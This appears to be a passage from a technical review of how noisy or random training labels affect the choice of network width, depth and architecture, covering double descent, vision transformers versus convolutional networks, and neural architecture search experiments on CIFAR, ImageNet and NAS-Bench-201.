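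As a network grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) places the peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a network can just fit every training label. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that flipping 10% or 20% of CIFAR-10's labels raised the peak for five-layer convolutional networks and moved it to larger sizes, because wrong labels are harder to fit. Whether a small network has lower test error than a larger one therefore depends on where their sizes fall relative to the peak.

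*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports results on both sides of the peak for networks that learn arithmetic from training data with some wrong answers. Networks too small to fit all the training examples often gave the correct answer even for examples labeled with a wrong one. Among networks large enough to fit them all, larger ones did better on new problems.

But at high noise rates the error can rise again as networks become very wide. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, call this the final ascent and explain it with a simplified model. The model is a two-layer linear network that predicts a number from d inputs. Its first layer is random and fixed, it has p hidden units, and it learns from n examples whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². Its expected squared error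 has three parts:

error = bias² + variance without label noise + variance from label noise.

The bias shrinks as the network gets wider, and the variance without label noise rises and then falls. The variance from label noise only rises. With width γ = p/d, weight decay strength λ and noise ratio κ = σ²d/n, it equals

(κ/2) · (γ + 2λ + 1 − [γ² + (3λ − 2)γ + 2λ² + 3λ + 1] / √[γ² + (2λ − 2)γ + λ² + 2λ + 1]).

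This is zero at zero width and approaches κ as width grows. The next table shows the total error for λ = 0.05 from the same analysis.

| Width γ | κ = 0 | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.548 | 0.776 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.182 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.095 | 0.588 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.633 |

Without noise, the widest network has the lowest error. At κ = 0.1, a width of 2 is slightly better than a width of 10. At κ = 0.64, a width of 1 is the best of the four, and the widest network has about 12% more error. Doubling the number of examples halves κ, so more data has the same effect as less noise. The narrowest network is the worst in every case, so in this model intermediate widths do better than small ones.

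Xue and colleagues then varied the number of filters in a ResNet-34. On the full CIFAR-10 with common settings, the final ascent did not appear at 40% random flips, so wide networks kept their advantage, but it did appear at 30% class-dependent flips. With a fifth of the data and stronger weight decay, 20% random flips were enough to produce it. Vision transformers showed the same pattern when the training set was small.

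Methods that protect against wrong labels made the final ascent stronger. With ELR, which keeps a network's predictions close to its earlier ones, the final ascent appeared on the full CIFAR-10 dataset at 40% random label flipping. Stronger weight decay has a similar effect because it helps networks of intermediate width most.

Removing parameters at random works differently from making a network narrower. Xue and colleagues fixed a random share of the weights at zero throughout training. With 20% flips on CIFAR-10, keeping more weights trainable was better. With 40% flips, an intermediate share gave the lowest loss, as it did for Inception-ResNet-v2 on Stanford Cars with about 30% and 70% web label errors. When they varied width and density together, wide networks with few trainable weights had the lowest loss.

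Most of these results concern test loss, which can rise while accuracy stays the same if a network becomes more confident in its mistakes. They also don't contradict Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's finding that memorization did large networks little harm, because that finding was obtained under moderate noise. The experiments support some caution about very wide networks when data are scarce and labels are bad, but they do not show that the smallest network resists wrong labels best.

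### Depth and size in pretrained transformers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into square patches and lets every patch draw information from all the others. A Swin transformer limits this exchange to nearby patches. Mots'oehli, Mogale and Baek (2025), in *Balancing Accuracy, Calibration, and Efficiency in Active Learning with Vision Transformers*, compared seven such networks, all pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR pictures with randomly flipped labels. They started each run with 1,024 correctly labeled pictures and added pictures with noisy labels in batches. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over training sets of different sizes and ways of choosing the pictures. The number after a ViT's name is its patch size in pixels.

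| Network | Layers | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large/32 | 24 | 94.6% | 93.7% | 92.7% | 90.5% | 84.1% | 72.8% |
| ViT-Large/16 | 24 | 94.2% | 93.1% | 91.6% | 89.0% | 81.3% | 67.0% |
| ViT-Base/16 | 12 | 92.6% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 86.9% | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| Swin-Base | 24 | 90.1% | 89.6% | 88.4% | 86.9% | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Swin-Small | 24 | 89.4% | 88.7% | 87.8% | 86.1% | 80.0% | 73.1% |
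| ViT-Base/32 | 12 | 88.3% | 86.7% | 85.4% | 82.3% | 76.9% | 66.7% |
| Swin-Tiny | 12 | 84.9% | 84.4% | 83.0% | 81.0% | 75.2% | 65.9% |

The networks rank in the same order as at zero noise up to 60% label noise on CIFAR-10 and up to 70% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, Swin-Base rises from fourth to second at 80% noise and to first at 90%.

Comparing Swin-Tiny with Swin-Small best isolates the effect of depth, because Mots'oehli and colleagues list the same embedding size for both but twice as many layers for Swin-Small. Swin-Small leads by 4.5 points on clean labels and 5.2 points at 60% noise. On CIFAR-100, its lead grows from 4.4 to 6.2 points. ViT-Large/32 also extends its lead over ViT-Base/32, although these two differ in width as well as depth.

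Mots'oehli and colleagues conclude that Swin transformers are less robust, but this reflects their lower accuracy more than their sensitivity to noise. When label noise on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% to 60%, Swin-Base lost 3.2 points of accuracy, ViT-Large/32 lost 4.1 and ViT-Base/16 lost 5.7. All seven networks started from pretrained features and stopped training early, which left little opportunity to memorize wrong labels. The results are therefore weak evidence about large networks trained from scratch for a long time.

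### Transformers, convolutional networks and pretraining

Khanal, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Robustness of Vision Transformers against Label Noise*, partly separated the effect of pretraining from that of network type. They trained ResNet-18, ViT-Small and ViT-Base on chest X-rays (three classes) and tissue images (nine classes), with up to 90% of the labels flipped at random.

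Without pretraining, transformers had no advantage. On the X-rays, ViT-Small and ResNet-18 did about equally well at all noise rates. On the tissue images, ResNet-18 was ahead, and its lead over ViT-Small widened at high noise and was statistically significant at rates from 50% to 80%.

Khanal and colleagues then pretrained the transformers on the same pictures without labels, so label errors could not affect this step. They hid 60% or 75% of each picture's patches and trained the network to reconstruct them. Pretraining improved accuracy on both datasets, most of all on tissue images at high noise rates. It also helped transformers trained with Co-teaching, in which two networks choose low-loss pictures for each other to train on. ViT-Base lost accuracy late in training even after pretraining.

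The comparison is incomplete because Khanal and colleagues did not pretrain ResNet-18. It shows that pretraining helps a transformer resist label noise, but not that a pretrained transformer beats an equally pretrained convolutional network.

In *GCI-ViTAL* (2024), Mots'oehli and Baek gave both types the same kind of pretraining. They started four networks from ImageNet features and trained only the last layer on CIFAR. The table shows their CIFAR-100 results for training images chosen at random.

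| Network | Type | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | convolutional | 56.9% | 51.2% | 46.0% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-34 | convolutional | 57.0% | 51.4% | 46.6% | 39.5% |
| ViT-Base/16 | transformer | 73.3% | 73.2% | 71.9% | 70.8% |
| Swin-Base | transformer | 71.5% | 69.7% | 67.7% | 64.7% |

The transformers lead at every noise rate, and their lead grows as the rate rises. But they received images enlarged to 224 pixels, while the convolutional networks received 32-pixel images. ImageNet features work poorly on images that small. On clean CIFAR-10 labels, the pretrained ResNet-34 reached 81%, compared with 95% for the ResNet-18 that Li and colleagues trained from scratch. Part of the gap therefore comes from image size, but the experiment can't show how much.

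*Learning from Noisy Labels with Contrastive Co-Transformer* (Han, Roy and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller difference between transformers and convolutional networks. It compared pairs of transformers that select pictures for each other with earlier methods built on convolutional networks. The strongest of these was JoCoR, which trains two networks to agree. On CIFAR-10, the transformers scored 86.0% against JoCoR's 85.7% at 20% random flips, 80.1% against 79.4% at 50%, and 27.4% against 27.8% at 80%. The training methods differed too, so even these small differences may have nothing to do with network type. At a stated rate of 80%, ResNet-18 with DivideMix scored 93%, which suggests that the training method matters far more than network type.

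Han and colleagues also trained plain networks with 45% of CIFAR-10's labels moved to one wrong class. The transformer improved slowly but finished with higher accuracy than the other network, which peaked early and then declined. Han and colleagues describe this other network as a 3-layer perceptron in one place and as a convolutional network in another, so it is unclear what they compared. Transformers do memorize wrong labels, as Becker and colleagues found with a ViT-B/32 on ImageNet.

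Pretraining also affects comparisons among convolutional networks. Jiang and colleagues trained seven, from MobileNet-V2 to EfficientNet-B5, with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 83.6%. When they fine-tuned the pretrained networks on noisy labels, the networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better. This relationship did not hold for networks trained from scratch, so a design's ImageNet accuracy is a useful guide under label noise mainly for people who reuse its pretrained parameters.

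## Architecture search with flipped and random labels

In architecture search, a program trains many candidate networks briefly, compares them on a validation set and keeps the best one. In experiments so far, wrong labels have done little harm during the search, although they could distort many of these comparisons before the final training begins. When Chen and colleagues flipped 60% of CIFAR-10's labels during the search, the selected networks lost at most 1.6 points of accuracy after retraining on clean labels. Retraining on flipped labels lowered accuracy by about 16 points.

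Architecture search can work even when every training label is random, partly because the most common set of candidate networks contains few bad ones and some ways of scoring candidates hardly depend on the labels.

### How a search works

Searching over whole networks takes a lot of computation, so most programs search for a cell, a small block with a few connections, and stack copies of it to build the network. Each connection performs one operation from a fixed list. The list may include convolutions with filters of different sizes, pooling (which summarizes neighboring values) and a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. Once the search has selected a cell, researchers build the full network and train it from scratch.

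Wrong labels can enter architecture search when the candidates train, when the program compares them on the validation set, and when the winner is retrained. The ranking theorem covers only the comparison. It implies that random flips in the validation labels leave the candidates in the right order if the program compares them by accuracy or another symmetric loss on enough pictures. Flips in the training labels change the candidates themselves and may harm some designs more than others.

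Chen and colleagues tested two search programs that make the comparison differently. DARTS, short for differentiable architecture search, tries all the operations at once. Every connection computes a weighted mixture

output = Σ w_o · o(x), with w_o = exp(α_o) / Σ exp(α_k),

where x is the input, o(x) is the result of operation o, and α_o is a score that DARTS learns. If a connection has three possible operations with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. DARTS alternates between two steps. It adjusts the network's ordinary parameters to reduce the loss on training pictures, and it adjusts the scores to reduce the loss on validation pictures. At the end, it keeps the operations with the highest weights and drops the others. Both steps use cross-entropy, which lacks the symmetry that the theorem requires.

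ENAS uses reinforcement learning to train a second network, the controller, to propose cells. The reward for each cell is its validation accuracy, so the controller gradually learns to propose more accurate ones. All the proposed networks share one set of parameters, so ENAS does not have to train each one from scratch. Because ENAS compares candidates by accuracy, flipped validation labels should distort its search less than they distort DARTS's.

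### Flipping 60% of CIFAR-10's labels

Chen and colleagues ran each program four times, flipping 60% of the training labels, 60% of the validation labels, both or neither. They then retrained each winning architecture with clean labels, with flipped labels and cross-entropy, and with flipped labels and robust log loss, the symmetric variant of cross-entropy. They also used the validation set to choose which epoch of the retraining to keep. The table gives accuracy on clean test labels.

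| Labels flipped during the search | DARTS, clean retraining | DARTS, flipped, cross-entropy | DARTS, flipped, robust log loss | ENAS, clean retraining | ENAS, flipped, cross-entropy | ENAS, flipped, robust log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 81.0% | 85.6% | 95.8% | 79.3% | 79.4% |
| Validation | 96.2% | 78.8% | 84.9% | 96.1% | 80.5% | 80.1% |
| Training | 95.4% | 81.4% | 87.1% | 95.8% | 78.6% | 79.2% |
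| Both | 96.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% | 95.9% | 80.3% | 79.8% |

All eight winners score between 95.4% and 97.0% after clean retraining, and between 78.6% and 81.6% after retraining on flipped labels with cross-entropy. The labels used for retraining therefore affect accuracy about ten times as much as the labels used for the search. Robust log loss recovers 5 to 6 points for the DARTS networks but almost nothing for the ENAS networks, and Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference.

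In the two columns for DARTS with flipped retraining labels, the search with flipped validation labels gave the worst network. Chen and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy ranked the candidates wrongly. This explanation fits the theorem but not the last row, where the validation labels were equally noisy and DARTS found its best networks for noisy retraining.

The strangest result is in the last row, where a search on fully flipped labels beat a search on clean ones when the resulting networks were retrained on flipped labels. The margin was 0.6 points with cross-entropy and 1.9 points with robust log loss. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the search adapted the design to the noise in the retraining labels. If so, people with noisy data would do better to search on their own noisy labels than on a clean dataset.

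Chance is a simpler explanation for the 1.9-point lead. Chen and colleagues give no spread across runs for this table, but a later experiment of theirs seems to repeat one of its settings. In both, DARTS searched on labels with 60% flips using cross-entropy, and the winner was retrained on flipped labels with robust log loss. The table lists 87.5% for this setting, but the later experiment found an average of 83.3% with a spread of 2.9 points. If the same procedure can give results 4 points apart, a lead of 1.9 points is weak evidence of a real difference.

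### Making the search resist wrong labels

In the later experiment, Chen and colleagues tested whether DARTS finds better networks when it uses robust log loss during the search. They retrained every selected network with robust log loss, so only the search differed. They flipped labels uniformly on CIFAR-10 and only within groups of related classes on CIFAR-100. The number after ± is the spread across runs.

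| Benchmark | Noise rate | ResNet-18 | DARTS, cross-entropy search | DARTS, robust log loss search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 92.1 ± 0.4% | 94.9 ± 0.2% | 94.7 ± 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 89.0 ± 0.1% | 91.0 ± 0.8% | 90.8 ± 1.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 82.8 ± 0.6% | 83.3 ± 2.9% | 86.2 ± 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 61.3 ± 0.6% | 67.8 ± 0.7% | 66.5 ± 1.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 53.5 ± 0.9% | 52.6 ± 1.0% | 53.7 ± 2.0% |
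| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 40.0 ± 2.2% | 39.2 ± 2.5% | 46.4 ± 2.7% |

At noise rates of 20% and 40%, the robust loss made no clear difference. Its effect ranged from −1.4 to +1.1 points, and most of these differences are smaller than the spread across runs. At 60%, it improved results by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10, which is about the spread of the cross-entropy runs, and by 7.2 points on CIFAR-100, where the evidence is stronger. The theorem doesn't cover the CIFAR-100 result because flips within groups are not uniform over all classes.

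Comparing DARTS with ResNet-18, a hand-designed network, shows how much the search helps. With cross-entropy, DARTS beat ResNet-18 by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 20% noise but by only 0.5 points at 60%. On CIFAR-100, its lead of 6.6 points at 20% noise disappeared at 40%. With the robust loss, DARTS still led at 60% noise, by 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 points on CIFAR-100. Searching with an ordinary loss may therefore be wasted effort when labels are very noisy.

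Chen and colleagues also checked whether the theorem's formula holds in practice. They built two networks from randomly chosen operations and trained each for 350 epochs, once on clean labels and once with 60% of labels flipped. The training loss on flipped labels stayed closer to the formula's prediction with robust log loss than with cross-entropy. The check provides little evidence about search, because it tested the formula for each network separately instead of testing whether flipping labels preserved the ranking of the two networks. It also used the loss on training labels, which a network can memorize.

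In *Towards a Robust Differentiable Architecture Search under Label Noise*, Simon, Koniusz and colleagues (2021) found that ordinary differentiable search methods, such as DARTS, do worse when class labels are noisy. They tried a different remedy based on the information bottleneck principle, which holds that a good internal representation keeps what helps to predict the label and discards other details of the input. A network needs such details to memorize wrong labels, so discarding them should make memorization harder.

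### Searching with random labels

In *Neural Architecture Search with Random Labels*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2021) gave every training picture a random label that stayed the same throughout training.

The method first trains a shared network that contains every candidate architecture as one path through it. Each training step picks one path at random and updates only the parameters on that path. After 250 epochs, a search program compares candidates using their parameters from the shared network, without training them separately. It starts with 100 candidates, keeps the best 30, combines and alters them to produce new ones, and repeats this for 20 rounds.

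Comparing these candidates by validation accuracy would be pointless, since a network trained on random labels can only guess. Zhang and colleagues measured instead how far training had moved each candidate's parameters. If V₀ is the list of a candidate's parameters before training and V_t the same list afterward, the angle between them is

angle = arccos[ (V₀ · V_t) / (|V₀| · |V_t|) ].

An angle of zero means that training did not change the list's direction. Zhang and colleagues assumed that a larger angle means a network learns faster, and that networks that learn fast are usually accurate.

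Zhang and colleagues tested this on NAS-Bench-201, a set of 15,625 cells. The benchmark includes the accuracy of a trained network for every cell, so researchers can check any ranking against the real one. Zhang and colleagues trained with either true or random labels and ranked the cells by either validation accuracy or the angle. The table gives each ranking's agreement with the real one (Kendall's tau) over all the cells and, for CIFAR-10, the test accuracy of the chosen cell. ImageNet16-120 is a version of ImageNet with 120 classes and very small images.

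| Training labels | Score | Tau, CIFAR-10 | Tau, CIFAR-100 | Tau, ImageNet16-120 | Winner's accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Validation accuracy | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 92.1% |
| True | Angle | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 93.8% |
| Random | Validation accuracy | 0.09 | −0.02 | −0.03 | 80.6% |
| Random | Angle | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 93.5% |

A tau of 0.51 means that the angle with random labels put about 75% of all pairs of cells in the right order. Validation accuracy put 71% in the right order with true labels and 54% with random labels, where chance would give 50%. The angle with true labels did best, at 83%, so true labels still help. But the gain from replacing validation accuracy with the angle was larger than the loss from replacing true labels with random ones.

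Validation accuracy was also a weak baseline. Thousands of candidates share the same parameters, so the parameters don't suit any one candidate especially well, and a candidate's accuracy in the shared network is a poor guide to its accuracy after separate training. Zhang and colleagues also tried a random search, which draws 100 cells and keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy in a shared network trained on true labels. The chosen cell reached 92.1% on CIFAR-10, the same as the full search with true labels and validation accuracy. The random-label search beat both by 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, and it beat the random search by 3.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.9 on ImageNet16-120.

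The angle is informative only after training. When Zhang and colleagues measured it between two untrained sets of parameters, the architectures it selected were worse than those from the random search. The measure also depends on decisions unrelated to training. A skip connection has no parameters, so researchers must decide what to enter for it in the list. Zhang and colleagues left it empty for NAS-Bench-201 and used a fixed set of values for the other sets of candidates, and they give only a tentative reason for the difference. If they chose these entries by comparing results, some information from true labels got into the method.

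The advantage over ordinary search shrinks on larger problems. Zhang and colleagues ran a random-label search on ImageNet pictures, using the DARTS candidates, and then trained the winner on the true labels, where it reached 75.9% accuracy. The winners of true-label searches on the same candidates reached 76.0% with DARTS and 75.8% with PC-DARTS, a later variant. On a third set of candidates, built from blocks designed for mobile phones, the random-label winner reached 75.6%, and the winners of five true-label searches reached between 74.8% and 75.6%.

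### Searching without labels

A search can also do without class labels. In *Are Labels Necessary for Neural Architecture Search?* (2020), Liu, Dollár and colleagues trained candidate networks on tasks whose answers a program can generate from the picture. The three tasks were to tell whether a picture had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, to restore the colors of a gray picture, and to put shuffled pieces of a picture back in order.

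Liu and colleagues drew 500 networks at random from a set of candidates, trained each one on these tasks and on ordinary classification, and compared the rankings. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Spearman's rank correlation, which like Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, was typically above 0.8. Such agreement could arise just because large networks tend to do better at every task, so for the DARTS candidates they used only networks whose size and amount of computation were within 20% of those of one standard network. The ranking from a task on CIFAR-10 had a correlation of about 0.8 with the ranking from classification on ImageNet, compared with 0.9 for classification on CIFAR-10. The 500 networks trained only briefly, for 5 or 10 epochs on ImageNet, so the experiment compares early rankings, not the results of full training.

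Liu and colleagues then ran DARTS with each task in place of classification and trained the architectures it chose on ImageNet's labels for 250 epochs. The search used images from ImageNet, a larger 14-million-image version of ImageNet, or Cityscapes, whose usual labels mark the object each pixel belongs to. The table gives the chosen architectures' accuracy on ImageNet.

| Pictures used for the search | Search with human labels | Rotation | Colors | Shuffled pieces |
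|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.3% | 75.8% | 75.7% | 75.9% |
| Larger ImageNet | 75.9% | 75.7% | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| Cityscapes | 75.8% | 75.9% | 75.2% | 75.5% |

Human labels gave the best result by only about half a point when the search used the same ImageNet images as the final training. When the search used other images, it did about as well without labels. The network that the original DARTS work found with CIFAR-10's labels reached 74.9% under the same training, lower than every network in the table.

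Someone with unreliable labels could therefore search without them, but would still need labels to train the chosen architecture. Liu and colleagues also point out that people usually designed the sets of candidate architectures over years of work with labeled data. Although their searches used no labels, the list of operations and the way the cells fit together already reflected much of the knowledge gained from labels.

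Another approach scores candidate networks before any training. In *NASI*, Shu, Cai and colleagues (2021) use the size of a network's initial gradients to estimate how fast it will learn. These gradients measure how strongly the loss reacts to small changes in the parameters. They favor networks with large gradients, up to a limit beyond which training becomes unstable. The gradients are computed using the labels, but replacing the labels with random ones barely changed the scores.

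When searches over the DARTS candidates on CIFAR-10 used true labels, the winning networks had an average test error of 2.95%, compared with 2.90% for random labels and 2.97% for random numbers in place of pictures. Each average covers five searches, and the spread across searches was 0.10 to 0.13 points, so the three results are indistinguishable. They are also close to the 2.97% average error that a different study with a similar recipe found for networks drawn at random from the same set. Labels may have made no difference here mainly because the choice of network had so little effect on test error.

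Scores of this kind are now common. *ZAPS* (2026) describes them as zero-cost proxies, which need only a single pass through an untrained network and take seconds instead of hours. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) combines five of them into a first ranking of networks. One uses a small batch of unlabeled pictures, and the others use random numbers, a uniform input or just the number of parameters. The method then refines the ranking with validation results from early training, which require labeled pictures. *CoRA-NAS* calls its first stage label-free because that stage never uses the accuracy of trained networks, but wrong labels could still affect the second stage.

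### Why wrong labels do so little harm

The winners from the DARTS set most likely did equally well because almost every candidate in it is good. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, drew 214 networks at random from the set and trained them fully on CIFAR-10's labels. The worst reached 96.2% accuracy, the best 97.6% and the average 97.0%. Chen and colleagues' eight winners span about the same range after retraining on clean labels, so picking cells at random might have produced similar results. Chen and colleagues also suggest that their winners did equally well because the set of cells is limited.

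Yang and colleagues also trained 32 of these networks twice, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the pictures. Kendall's tau between the two accuracy rankings was 0.48, although a network's accuracy changed by only 0.13 points on average. Even a search with perfect labels could hardly find the best network in such a set, because the best network changes with the seed. The training recipe mattered more, as accuracy differed by over 3 points between the simplest and most elaborate recipes.

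This explanation depends on the set of candidates. *Rethink DARTS Search Space and Renovate a New Benchmark* (2023) describes a redesigned set in which more than 250 random networks differed much more in accuracy than in the original set. On CIFAR-10, the three best search methods beat the average random network by 1.3 points in the redesigned set, compared with less than 0.5 points in the original. Flipped labels could do more damage in a set like this, because choosing a bad network lowers accuracy more.

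On NAS-Bench-201, the search with random labels found cells that reach 93.5%. A narrow range of accuracies can't explain this result either, because the cells differ a great deal, and one winner reached only 80.6%. A better explanation is that learning speed is a useful sign of quality and can be measured with any labels. Shu, Wang and Cai (2019), in *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search*, found that five popular search methods all produce wide, shallow cells, in which most steps connect directly to the cell's inputs. When they rewired these cells at random, the deeper and narrower versions learned more slowly. Search programs train each candidate only briefly, which favors fast learners.

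Learning speed can help a search avoid bad networks, but it is less useful for choosing among good ones, because the networks that learn fastest are not always the most accurate after full training. When Shu, Wang and Cai changed the five cells to the widest and shallowest possible form, the error fell for all five on CIFAR-100, but rose for four on CIFAR-10 and for all five on a small version of ImageNet.

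The angle probably measures more than speed of learning. Zhang and colleagues also tried drawing new random labels at every training step, so the network had nothing to learn or memorize. The angle still picked good cells on CIFAR-10 (93.7%) and CIFAR-100 (71.5%), but it failed on ImageNet16-120, where the selected cell's accuracy fell from 43.7% to 27.5%. On the CIFAR sets, the angle must partly reflect how strongly a cell's parameters react to training of any kind.

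It is harder to confirm that architecture search genuinely resists flipped labels, as the ranking theorem predicts. The ENAS results fit the prediction, since the winning architectures were equally good after retraining on clean labels whether or not the validation labels had been flipped, but a narrow set of candidates would produce the same result. The success of random-label search does not support the prediction, because Zhang and colleagues had to stop using validation accuracy to make the search work.

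All of these searches used artificial flips or random labels. Real errors could harm a search more, because they often follow a pattern, and the search would favor candidates that learn that pattern.

### Searching for a better noise filter

Most research on wrong labels has focused on loss functions and on selecting training images, and much less on changing the network, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Label-Noise Resistant Learning via Optimal Brain Damage Masking*. Their method keeps the architecture fixed but switches off less important connections in the last layer during training, so that wrong labels affect the rest of the network through fewer connections.

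In *Neural Architecture Search of Sample Reweighting Networks for Complex Distribution Shift*, Sugawara, Uchida and Shirakawa (2026) kept the classifier fixed as a 32-layer ResNet and searched over designs for a small second network that gives each training picture a weight between 0 and 1. Ideally, mislabeled pictures get a weight near 0.

An earlier version of this weighting network took only each picture's loss as input. That fails when some classes also have very few pictures, because pictures from rare classes have a high loss even when their labels are right. Sugawara and colleagues therefore gave the network the recorded label and the classifier's internal representation of the picture. They searched over the number and size of the network's layers and which classifier layer supplies the representation, training each of 100 designs from scratch.

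They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise and uneven classes, where the largest class had 20 or 100 times as many images as the smallest. The table gives test accuracy averaged over three runs.

| Kind of noise | Largest class vs. smallest | Standard weighting network | Largest design in the search | Design found by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular wrong class | 20 times | 73.8% | 75.4% | 77.4% |
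| One particular wrong class | 100 times | 59.9% | 65.3% | 67.3% |
| Uniform | 20 times | 74.4% | 73.2% | 75.9% |
| Uniform | 100 times | 55.2% | 58.0% | 61.4% |

The search gained 1.5 to 7.4 points over the standard weighting network, and 2 to 3.4 points over using the largest design. The smaller gains are uncertain because there were only three runs, with spreads of up to 5 points. On CIFAR-100, the gains over the standard network were below 1 point. Sugawara and colleagues suggest that the rarest classes there had too few correctly labeled images, about 15 in one setting and 3 in the other, for any weighting network to distinguish right labels from wrong ones.

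The search favored weighting networks with three or more layers when wrong labels went to one particular class, and networks with one or two layers when the noise was uniform. Sugawara and colleagues think a fixed pattern of errors takes a deeper network to learn, but they have not tested this.

Their search also avoided a common source of wrong labels by comparing designs on up to 500 correctly labeled pictures. The weighting network learned from up to 500 more, so someone with a noisy dataset would have to check up to 1,000 labels by hand before starting.
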